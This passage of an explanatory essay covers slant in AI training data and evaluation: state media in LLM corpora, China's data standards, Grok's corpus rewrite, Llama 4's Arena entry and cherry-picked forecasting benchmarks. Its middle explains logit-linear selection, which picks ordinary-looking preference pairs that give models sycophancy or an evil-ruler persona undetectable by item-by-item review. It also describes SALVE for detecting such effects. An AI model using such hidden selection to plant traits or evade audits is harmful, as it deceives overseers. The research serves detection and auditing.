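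Such a gap could have other causes. People who write in Chinese may be more favorable to China than people who write in English, even without government direction. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training data, its languages and the moderation of its answers all at once, and that outsiders struggle to separate these influences. Waight and colleagues concede that none of their studies is decisive alone. Together, the studies make a good case that state text influences commercial models, but it is still unknown how much of the 75% that text accounts for.

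The last of the six studies covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about it tended to be in that language compared with English. The pattern didn't appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so it is not just that some languages produce more favourable answers about everything. But this is still a correlation between countries, and countries with little press freedom have other things in common that might explain it.

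Smaller languages may be more exposed to political slant because, when there is little other text, one persistent publisher can supply a large part of what a model learns. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

### China's rules for training sources

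Chinese developers must also select data themselves. The current rules are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation that took effect on 1 November 2025. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an existing dataset, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. After collection, it must check another sample and drop the source if the share exceeds 5%.

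"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content. Many would be uncontroversial inclusions in most countries, such as the promotion of terrorism or violations of privacy. Others are political, including incitement to subvert state power and harming the national image. A companion standard that took effect on the same day, the administration's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers training data in more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* and notes that the draft's idea of safety extends to censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

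Because the threshold applies to whole sources, it can remove far more than the forbidden content. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles count as harming China's image, a company that follows the standard would have to leave out the entire newspaper, including its sports reports and recipes. If the figure is 4%, the company may use the newspaper but must filter out the offending articles. In a compliance check, assessors manually inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of forbidden content.

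The standard also requires companies that use foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but it gives no ratio. If much of the domestic text repeats government scripts, this requirement brings in more of the material that Waight and colleagues traced.

GB/T means that a standard is recommended, but this one supports the procedure companies use to register their services with the authorities. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. CSET, which translated this standard too, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

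The effect of these data rules on answers is hard to isolate. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek's R1 with GPT-4o, R1 gave the more pro-Chinese answer to 99% of the prompts. But they ran the comparison before the standard took effect, and the standard also regulates answers, requiring at least 90% of a sample of a model's output to be free of the listed risks. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* therefore distinguishes restrictions that companies impose because the state requires them from slant that a model picks up from society through its training data. A model's answers alone often don't show which of the two is responsible.

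### Grok and the plan to rewrite its training data

In a post on 20 June 2025, Elon Musk announced a plan to change training data on a much larger scale (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). He wrote that xAI would use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and deleting errors, and would then retrain Grok on the result. He gave as his reason that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage".

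Musk also asked users of the social network X for "divisive facts", meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. Even if every contribution were accurate, a collection made this way would over-represent truths that annoy one side. The rewriting goes beyond selection, because Grok's output would determine what counted as missing or wrong, and any slant or mistake in that output would become training data for its successor.

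Musk said the aim was accuracy. Kumar (2025) adds in *'Too much garbage'* that Musk had repeatedly criticised ChatGPT and similar models for "woke" answers, which suggests that the political direction of the answers also mattered. The posts are good evidence of what Musk intended, but they can't show what xAI later put into Grok's training data.

The owner's politics had not determined an earlier Grok's answers. It leaned left in Rozado's political tests, like the other chatbots, according to The Decoder. Rozado found this leaning in fine-tuned models but not in models that had only been pretrained, although the pretrained models often answered too incoherently for the comparison to mean much.

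The Grokipedia experiment gives some idea of what retraining on text rewritten by Grok could do. Two models ended up clearly further to the right after training on Grokipedia than after training on Wikipedia. The experiment used Qwen3, however, and Elbouanani and colleagues warn against treating the result as a reproduction of Grok.

A chatbot's answers can also change without any new training data. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up South Africa's racial politics. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a particular political topic. Developers can produce such effects through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. A new system prompt works immediately and doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is not a case of data selection.

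Changes in Grok's public answers from one month to the next reflect the combined effect of training and instructions. To separate the two, a tester would have to run two versions of the model with the same instructions, or run one version with the old instructions and then the new ones.

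## Ordinary-looking training examples that change a model's traits

Anyone who reads the right-leaning posts or slanted economics answers in those fine-tuning experiments can guess roughly what a model will learn from them, but a dataset can also change a model in ways that none of its examples reveal. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected pairs of replies from an ordinary preference dataset, without writing any new examples. Models trained on the selected pairs brought up a particular animal in unrelated answers, replied in a language that didn't occur in the data, or answered like an evil ruler.

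This is cherry-picking, but the researchers did it openly to find out whether it was possible.

### How the selection works

The researchers' method, called logit-linear selection, starts from an instruction that describes a trait, such as a love of owls. A language model then rates each pair of replies with and without this instruction. A pair scores highly if the instruction raises the model's preference for the chosen reply over the rejected one. The researchers then train a model on the highest-scoring pairs, without ever giving that model the instruction.

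A pair of replies about tax returns can score above zero even though neither mentions a bird, because the instruction slightly changes the probability of nearly every text, often for no reason a person would recognise. One such pair has practically no effect on a model, but thousands that all lean slightly the same way do.

### Log-linearity

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect with an assumption about language models in general, log-linearity. It holds that for any instruction, prompt and reply,

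log Pr(reply | prompt, instruction) ≈ φ(instruction) · ψ(prompt, reply)

Here φ turns an instruction into a vector (a list of numbers), and ψ does the same for a prompt together with a reply. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The lists can be surprisingly short. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes on the work that are also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, report that about 10,000 numbers capture much of the structure, although the number of possible texts is astronomical. Earlier measurements by three of the paper's authors found this pattern in a range of modern models. It was absent before training and emerged during pretraining.

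If the assumption holds, adding an instruction amounts to moving the model in a fixed direction, and every pair of replies points at least slightly along or against that direction. Syla and Li's working hypothesis is that fine-tuning mostly moves the model's default position and leaves ψ nearly unchanged. If so, training on many pairs pushes the model in the direction of their sum.

An idealised calculation shows how large the effect of selection can be. Suppose the pairs point in random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions. A typical pair then has a correlation of about 0.01, positive or negative, with the direction of the trait, and so does the sum of 25,000 randomly drawn pairs. If someone instead draws the 25,000 pairs from the tenth with the highest correlations, their average correlation is still below 0.02, but their sum has a correlation of about 0.94, because the small components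 along the trait add up while the rest mostly cancel out. The real figure is probably lower, because chosen replies tend to be better than rejected ones in similar ways, and those similarities also add up.

The theory makes three predictions. First, ordinary preference data should be enough to produce such effects, and should work better than examples with a single reply, which tend to point in similar directions. Second, the method should work for many traits. Third, pairs selected with one model should also affect other models if their versions of ψ are similar.

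The paper also includes a theorem that, roughly, a model trained on the selected pairs shifts in a direction correlated with the shift the instruction would have caused. The proof assumes that the scoring model is nearly the same as the one being trained, so it does not cover transfer to other model families. Predicting that transfer requires the separate assumption that different models share ψ. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of slides for a discussion of the paper, ends with the question of whether log-linearity or something else explains the effects.

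### Owls, Spanish and an evil ruler

Shetty (2026), who co-wrote the paper, describes the experiments in the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. The data came from Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants. An open model, OLMo 2 7B, scored its preference pairs. The team kept the top-scoring tenth and removed examples directly related to the trait.

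In the animal tests, the instruction was to love a certain animal and mention it in everything the model wrote. The team removed every example that mentioned the animal. It then gave the trained models ten general prompts, 100 times each, and counted how many answers mentioned the animal. One model, asked to explain personal budgeting, warned of large unexpected bills, calling them "the elephant in the bushes".

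For the language tests, the instruction demanded replies in a language such as Spanish, and the team restricted the training data to English. For the persona, it described an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity, and another language model judged how many of the trained model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. When a prompt cast one trained model as the ruler of a kingdom, it recommended punishing dissent harshly and rewriting public narratives. (The prompt invites an answer in character, but not necessarily a tyrant's.)

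The language tests are the most convincing, because a reply in English cannot demonstrate a habit of answering in Spanish. The filter in the animal tests was weaker, because removing every mention of owls may leave passages about other birds of prey, where a careful reader might find traces of the trait. The researchers also cut the replies in these tests down to their opening words, which made the data look less ordinary than the description suggests. A reader would notice the cuts but could not infer the trait from them.

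The selected data also worked on models from other families, in both the animal and evil ruler experiments. In the language experiment in the Stanford slides, OLMo 2 7B was both the scoring model and the trained model.

Preference training might change these traits whichever pairs it uses, so a comparison with randomly chosen pairs is essential. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) made this comparison in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They used a smaller scoring model, OLMo 2 1B, to select 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and another 25,000 for misalignment. They trained five models on each set, four of them unrelated to the scoring model.

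To measure sycophancy, they asked 500 factual questions in which the user suggested either a right or a wrong answer. A sycophantic model is much more accurate when the suggestion is right. To measure misalignment, they had GPT-4o judge answers to 35 open-ended questions. Models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than both the original models and models trained on 25,000 random pairs.

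In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reproduced the owl effect with four other preference datasets, including questions and answers from Stack Exchange. They measured the share of a model's short stories that featured owls, which was only 0.5% before training.

Not all preference data can be used this way. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, also found that selected parts of Tulu 2.5 made models more sycophantic. But the same method did not meaningfully increase sycophancy with "delta learning" data, in which the chosen reply typically comes from a stronger model than the rejected one. This would fit the theory if such pairs all differ in much the same way, leaving little variety to select from.

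### Subliminal learning

The paper's title alludes to an earlier discovery that Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue random-looking sequences of numbers. After they trained a "student" model on those numbers alone, the student named owls as its favourite animal more often.

In subliminal learning, a model with the trait writes the data, whereas logit-linear selection selects from existing data that people or other models wrote for other purposes. Log-linearity is one possible explanation for both. A model's replies under an instruction are, on average, more probable with the instruction than without it, so they lean towards the trait, as the selected pairs do.

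The two effects differ in how well they transfer between models. Number sequences usually transfer a trait only if teacher and student share a base model, the model developers start from before fine-tuning. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point. Weaker transfer can also occur between different base models. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and another copy of Qwen2.5 on a million number sequences that Qwen2.5 had written under an instruction to love cats. The Qwen2.5 copy then named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80% of answers. Llama 3.1 did so in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

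This contrast is hard to reconcile with the theory. If all models shared ψ, number sequences should spread traits about as well as selected preference data does. Perhaps ψ is more similar across models for meaningful text than for number sequences.

Another possibility is that meaningful text carries traces of the trait that people could find. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, researchers instruct a model to prefer something, have it answer ordinary questions, and filter out any answer that seems to reveal the preference. Training on the remaining answers still affects models from other families. Feng and colleagues looked at a version designed to promote Catholicism and found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. When they generated new answers and filtered them with a different model, the models trained on them named Catholicism only about half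 as often in one comparison. Similar traces might explain part of the effect of logit-linear selection across model families.

Feng and colleagues also combined the two approaches under a stricter filter. A model answered questions with and without an instruction to love owls, and each pair of answers became a training example. The researchers removed answers containing words such as "hoot" and had another model reject any that still hinted at owls. Training on 4,000 random pairs from those that remained barely transferred the love of owls. Training on the 4,000 highest-scoring pairs transferred it clearly in most configurations, so selection picked up a signal that the filters had missed.

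### Recovering the trait as text

Hu and colleagues developed SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization) to help reviewers discover the trait without first training a model on the data. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and searches for an instruction that makes the model fit the dataset as well as possible. SALVE starts with a string of vectors that replaces the instruction but doesn't correspond to any words, and adjusts it to fit the data. It then has the model put the string into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the wordings that fit best.

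Hu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited and unfiltered subliminal number data, no instruction fits the data better than the one the teacher received. In practice, 18 of the 20 instructions that SALVE recovered from subliminal number data named the right animal. With an earlier method that also translates vectors into words, 17 did so, and with seven other search methods, none did.

The preference data was the harder test. From the pairs selected for misalignment, SALVE recovered instructions such as "Imagine you're a malevolent AI". One instruction recovered from the sycophancy pairs included "agree with every single thing I say". A language model then used each recovered instruction to make five guesses about how training would change a model's behaviour, and another checked whether any guess matched the real trait. The score is the share of successes over ten repetitions per instruction.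 The table shows the scores for sycophancy, with three runs for each model.

| Model | Scores |
|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Rnj-1 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B (also the scoring model) | 1.0, 0.9, 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8, 0.1, 0.0 |

Five guesses make a match easier, and the grading was lenient. Llama scored 0.8 for a text about a very nice and funny friend, which never mentions agreeing with anyone. But lenient grading can't explain the whole result, because when Hu and colleagues ran SALVE on random pairs, it almost always returned generic instructions with scores near zero.

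A third of the sycophancy runs scored 0.1 or less, so one unremarkable result doesn't prove that a dataset is harmless. A failed run can also be misleading. One on OLMo 2 1B recovered an instruction to give mean replies, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy. Recovered instructions can also contain invented details, such as a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on datasets that researchers had built to carry a hidden effect. If a dataset has several effects, a single short instruction may capture only the strongest.

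A positive result from SALVE can show that a trait is present in the data, but not whether a particular model will acquire it. SALVE recovered animal preferences from number sequences even for models that barely changed when trained on them.

### The same data, different training

Whether a model acquires the trait depends heavily on how developers train it. Preference training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Feng and colleagues found that strengthening this penalty can increase hidden effects rather than prevent them. With a weak penalty, models barely picked up the owl trait from selected pairs. A stronger penalty increased the effect, but the strongest one they tried undid some or all of that increase.

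The number of parameters that training can change also affects how well traits transfer. Many developers save computing power by training only a small add-on called an adapter. In the number experiments, a model trained with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when training on the same 25,800 sequences updated all of the model's parameters. Small adapters also transferred traits from selected preference data better than full training did, though the differences among adapter sizes were less consistent. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an earlier forum post by Feng, reported that larger adapters transferred the owl trait better, so the effect of adapter size is still unsettled.

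These percentages are best-case results. For each configuration, Feng and colleagues tried several learning rates (how strongly each training step changes the model) and reported the result from the one that transferred the trait best while the model still wrote coherently. They disclosed this selection and also tried a more realistic rule, choosing the learning rate at which the model best predicted new number sequences. Under this rule, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but those for owls and dogs hardly did.

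### Why reading the examples is not enough

These experiments mean that nobody can certify a selected dataset by reading its examples one at a time. Each pair may be accurate, harmless and unrelated to the trait, and still contribute to it. Syla and Li conclude that audits must also consider the combined effect of the data. China's standard for training data would probably miss such a selection because it relies on checking individual items for forbidden content. A reviewer would learn more from the rule used to choose the pairs, or from comparing a model trained on the selected pairs with one trained on a random sample of the original collection. Both methods require information about the excluded pairs, and the comparison must also use the developer's own training settings.

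No deployed model is known to have been altered through logit-linear selection. The nearest real case involves OLMo 3, an openly released model. Blank and colleagues traced its sycophancy to the training stage that used preference pairs, although the data looked neutral. There is no sign that anyone chose those pairs to make the model sycophantic. When the researchers tried to remove the responsible examples, leaving out as many as 60,000 had only a weak effect on the sycophancy, although the same technique worked well against other unwanted behaviours.

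## Forecasting methods ranked on chosen test datasets

Developers can also get a flattering result by choosing which datasets to test a model on, without changing the training data. Forecasting is a good field for studying this because researchers can run many methods on the same public datasets. A forecasting method takes a time series (a sequence of measurements, such as monthly tourist arrivals) and predicts the next values. Papers that introduce a new method typically compare it with older ones on three to six datasets, although dozens are available.

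In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) worked out how much an author could gain from being free to choose the test datasets. They tested seven classical statistical methods and six neural networks on 13 datasets and ranked them by percentage error, which is the gap between the forecast and the true value divided by the average of the two. If a method predicts 110 visitors and 90 come, the error is 20%. For each method, they then looked for the selection of datasets that gave it the best rank, starting with one dataset and adding more.

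An author who reports results on four of 13 datasets can choose from 715 sets of four, and the results table would be accurate for each. With the right set, the author could present any one of 6 of the 13 methods (46%) as the best.

| Datasets reported | Possible choices | Methods that could come first | Methods that could reach the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 286 | 7 (54%) | 12 (92%) |
| 4 | 715 | 6 (46%) | 10 (77%) |
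| 6 | 1,716 | about 4 | 10 (77%) |

The "about 4" is an estimate. Roque and colleagues report that going from three datasets to six reduces the risk of naming a wrong winner by about 40%, and a 40% drop from seven methods would leave about four. (They write of 13 datasets but list 14, which would allow 1,001 choices of four.)

These figures describe the worst case. They count every method that wins in at least one of the 715 choices of datasets, so a method that wins in one counts as much as a method that wins in hundreds. An author who drew four datasets at random would sometimes name a wrong winner too, but the percentages don't measure how often. Readers can easily miss this because Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" even for random selection.

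Once an author has the errors on all 13 datasets, a short program can search the 715 choices for a favourable one in an instant. An AI agent that runs its own experiments could do the same.

### Which methods gain most

The methods with the most uneven results benefited most from cherry-picked datasets. TCN and Informer, both neural networks, ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th depending on the dataset. An author could present Informer as the best method using as many as five datasets, and TCN using as many as six. Each would then rank above NHITS, a neural network that tied with ETS, a classical method, for the best median rank across all the datasets. ETS's ranks varied less than those of NHITS, although it came 12th on one dataset. The ranks of DeepAR, another neural network, also varied widely, but it did worst overall.

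If a forecasting method ranks first on some datasets and last on others, an author can make it look excellent by leaving out the datasets where it ranks last. Selecting datasets can't improve the rank of a method that comes fourth on all of them.

Roque and colleagues did not test why some methods perform so unevenly. One plausible reason is that the datasets differ so much. Informer's developers designed it for long sequences and released two of the datasets, each a single hourly series of 17,420 measurements. The yearly series from M3, an older forecasting competition, average only about 28 measurements.

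### Two older demonstrations

Researchers had already shown that a careful choice of datasets can make a bad method look good. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues maintain a public archive of time series for classification, in which a program assigns each series to a category, such as the signal that a cricket umpire is giving. In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), they wrote a passage from an imaginary paper that compared a new method, FQT, with a standard one on 20 datasets from the archive. FQT made fewer errors on all of them, and on one it cut the error rate from 14.8% to 8.0%.

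The numbers were real, but FQT ("First Quarter Truncation") is the standard method applied after discarding the first 25% of every series. FQT reduced the error rate by at least one percentage point on only 19 of the 85 datasets then in the archive, and the table of 20 included all 19. On one of the datasets the table omitted, FQT lowered accuracy by 23 points.

In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) compared two well-known methods: logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs, and gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model that Rotterdam used. The trees were clearly better on average across 66 datasets. The researchers then kept only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression, one of almost nine million possible choices of five. On those five, logistic regression was significantly better by a standard test (p ≈ 0.0026).

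Their mathematics explains why it isn't enough to demand more datasets. Suppose that a new method is no better than the old one, and that its advantage on each dataset is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A one-sided test at the 5% level calls the average advantage over n datasets significant if it exceeds 1.645/√n. If an author has N datasets and reports only the best one, the chance of a significant result is

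1 − 0.95^N

This comes to 49% for 13 datasets and 97% for 66. An author who reports the best 10 of 30 does even better. The average advantage on those 10 will be a little over 1, while the test requires only 0.52. With the best 100 of 300, the average is about the same but the test requires 0.16.

Roque and colleagues, by contrast, found that reporting more datasets makes false winners rarer. The two results are compatible because their study kept the pool at 13 datasets, so an author who reported six had to show nearly half of them. A long table of results is therefore reassuring only if it omits few suitable datasets.

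The same problem affects language benchmarks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models ranked first. That is about a tenth of the models, far below the 46% in forecasting, perhaps because many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one design.

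### How common selective testing is

These demonstrations show what an author could do, but evidence of what authors actually do is harder to get and comes mostly from other fields.

In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) examined 28 papers on feature selection, the task of deciding which columns of a table a model should use. The papers tested their methods on 2 to 19 datasets. On average, the new methods beat all their competitors on 78% of the datasets. In 10 of the 25 papers that made this comparison, they did so on every dataset.

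New methods won less often in papers that used more datasets and more competitors. The numbers of datasets, competitors and new methods in a paper together accounted for 33% of the variation in win rates. That is modest, since three unrelated variables would account for about 12% by chance in a sample of 25.

Selective testing would produce this pattern, but it could also have innocent explanations. Beating every competitor is harder when there are more of them. The early papers also used the fewest datasets, and Ebiele and colleagues point out that it was probably easier to improve on existing methods when the field was young. The 78% is probably too high, because when a paper reported several set-ups, the researchers recorded only the one in which the new method won most often.

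A survey of methods for cleaning up DNA measurements better accounts for the possibility that newer methods win because they have improved. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examined pairs of methods that several papers had compared. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons in papers introducing it, but only 64% of comparisons of the same pairs by researchers who had developed neither method. Newer methods were thus better on the whole, but by less than their developers' papers suggested.

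The choice of datasets is only one possible cause of this gap. Developers know their own method best, and they are more likely to look for a bug when it does badly than when a competing method does. They can also choose the measure of success.

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, came closest to isolating the effect of the datasets. They took two methods for finding subtypes of cancer and two for analysing gene activity, and tested each with the datasets, competitors and measures that the developers of the other method in its pair had used. Three of the four did worse than in their original papers, mainly because of the different datasets. This is direct evidence that published rankings depend on the choice of datasets, though from only four methods. Developers may have more experience with one kind of data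 or have built their method for it, so the result is not evidence of bad faith.

None of these studies found an author who had tested a method on other datasets and hidden the results. Proving that would require records of the unpublished tests, which outsiders rarely see. It is fair to conclude that papers tend to make the methods they introduce look better than they are and that the choice of datasets contributes to this, but nobody knows how much of that choice is deliberate.

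### Good reasons to leave datasets out

Testing a method on every dataset can take a long time. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, measured how long 21 forecasting methods took. DeepAR, which needs fresh training for each task, took a median of 1,114 seconds per 100 series. Some classical methods exceeded a six-hour limit on a single task. Running time is a weaker excuse for testing pretrained models on only some datasets, because these models need no further training. The most accurate of them, Chronos-2, took less than a second per 100 series.

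Some datasets also don't suit a method's purpose. Croston's method, one of the 13 that Roque and colleagues tested, is meant for products that sell only occasionally, so a poor forecast of daily road traffic is weak evidence against it. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, compare excluding such datasets to the way clinical trials may leave out patients who cannot take the test that measures the outcome. They recommend that researchers set criteria for including datasets, such as a range of sizes, and report every later exclusion with the reason for it.

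Dau and colleagues approve of a paper that used only 17 of their datasets, chosen because its method was slow and these had relatively few cases. They reject another common reason for leaving datasets out, lack of space, since one chart can summarise any number of datasets.

Researchers also reuse test datasets that earlier papers chose. Developers of long-range forecasting models tend to test them on the same few datasets of electricity use, road traffic and weather. This makes new results comparable with old ones, but it favours methods that suit those datasets.

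### Fixed suites and rules set in advance

One remedy is to test methods on a fixed set of datasets, so that researchers can't choose their own. Shchur and colleagues cite the study of cherry-picking in forecasting as a reason for building fev-bench, a suite of 100 tasks from 96 datasets in fields ranging from energy to health care. A method that crashes or runs out of time on a task receives the score of a simple baseline, so failed tasks still count toward its average. Developers who can't run the full suite can use a 20-task version that gives a similar ranking.

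The researchers also tested how much the ranking depends on which tasks are included. They recalculated the results 1,000 times, each time using 100 tasks drawn at random from the suite, with repeats allowed. Chronos-2 kept a clear lead over the other models. The next two, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, were too close to separate.

This kind of resampling cannot detect a slant in the suite as a whole, because every draw comes from the same 100 tasks. Several of the people who chose those tasks also developed Chronos-2. Unusually, 46 of the tasks come with additional information, such as prices or weather, which Chronos-2 can use and most other pretrained models ignore. On 42 of these tasks, Chronos-2 reduced the baseline's error by 47.0% with the additional information and by 40.9% without it, so the choice of tasks helped its score. There is still a good argument for that choice, since forecasters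 in fields such as retail rely on such information.

A fixed suite also leaves researchers to choose how to score the forecasts. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, found that their company's method ranked 2nd of 19 at forecasting total sales but 23rd of 25 at forecasting sales to individual customers. A developer can also test many versions of a model on a fixed suite and submit only the best.

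Another remedy lets authors use only a few datasets, provided they choose them by a rule that ignores the results. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, describe each dataset by a list of numbers, such as statistics of its series. One of their rules starts with the dataset farthest from the average and keeps adding whichever dataset is least like those already selected. They tested several rules on results for 35 time series classification methods and 112 datasets. With the best rule, the ranking from five datasets had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all 112, where 1 would mean the same order.

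Random selection did almost as well as the best rule, with an average correlation of about 0.92 compared with 0.95 over selections of 2 to 20 datasets. For recommender systems, which suggest products or films, the rules brought little or no improvement. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from choosing datasets without regard to the results, which a random draw also does. Papers usually advertise first place, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the right method ranks first.

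An author could still try several rules and report the most flattering selection. The 0.95 is the best result from several combinations of rules and dataset descriptions. To prevent this, authors would have to commit to a rule before running any tests, and others would have to be able to check that they followed it. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers could get access to the UCR archive only if they informally promised to test on all its datasets, which was a weak form of such a commitment. According to Dau and colleagues, some of them used only a few, and may have avoided citing the archive so that nobody would notice.

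## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Developers who have no say over the test datasets can still choose which version of a model to submit. The best-documented dispute over this concerns Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in April 2025, and Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares language models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched the site in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Companies like to cite its ranking when they release a model. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores (Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*).

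### How votes become a rating

A visitor to the Arena types a prompt, and two anonymous models reply. The visitor votes for the better reply and only then learns which models wrote them. The Arena has no answer key, so a model's score depends on what voters ask and which replies they like.

The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that also works for rating chess players. It assumes that each model has a fixed strength and that only the gap between two models' scores matters:

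P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of its battles, and one with a lead of 20 points about 53%. A program searches for the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable. Two models' scores can therefore be compared even if the models never met, as long as they faced some of the same opponents.

### Two versions of Maverick

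Meta released two Llama 4 models on the first weekend of April 2025, the smaller Scout and the mid-sized Maverick. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Maverick quickly took second place on Chatbot Arena. In its announcement, Meta credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

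Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter article from the same month, reported that many people found the model's behaviour on the Arena drastically different from its behaviour elsewhere, even when they followed Meta's recommended instructions. The article called the published results fake, which goes a little far because the votes were real and Meta had mentioned the experimental version. But anyone who saw Maverick in second place would naturally have assumed they could download the model that earned that rank.

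On 8 April the Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the battles and a statement, which Willison reproduced. They wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They also added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025).

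The drop in rank may exaggerate the difference in quality. The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between scores were often marginal, and that Qwen 2.5, an older model, ranked above some widely used models from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the downloadable version 15th of 101 models at the time of its release, in an index that uses tests in subjects such as mathematics. The two lists contain different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable, but neither rank is close to second place.

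heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental". But visitors couldn't tell from the label that the result did not apply to the freely available model. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Meta chose a version tuned to please voters and advertised its score, so "cherry-picking" is a fair word, even though the announcement included a partial disclosure.

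### Meta's denial and LeCun's statement

An anonymous post alleged that Meta's leadership had mixed benchmark test sets into the later stages of training. The post was supposedly written by a Meta employee who had resigned over the matter (Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*). Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, called the allegation "simply not true" (ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*). He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to differences in how cloud services had set up the models (Digital Watch's *Meta’s AI benchmarking practices under scrutiny*).

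In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team "used different models ..." (Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*). Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted to using unreleased versions, fine-tuned for specific tasks, to raise its scores on those tasks.

LeCun's statement does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can use a different model for each benchmark (selection) without training on test questions (leakage). LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, but The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving Meta for his own startup, on poor terms with parts of the company. His statement supports the existing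 account of the Arena episode but adds little detail.

Using different models for different benchmarks can produce a set of scores that no single model could achieve. Suppose a company has three equally good variants whose scores on each benchmark vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. Reporting the best score on every benchmark will add about 1.7 points per benchmark on average. Anyone who repeats the tests with the same variants will get the same scores, but nobody can use a single model that achieves them all.

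### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

At the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the Arena based on about 2 million battles and 243 models. Its main criticism was that a few companies could test many variants in private, see how each scored, and make only one public.

To count these variants, the researchers ran a script that started about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

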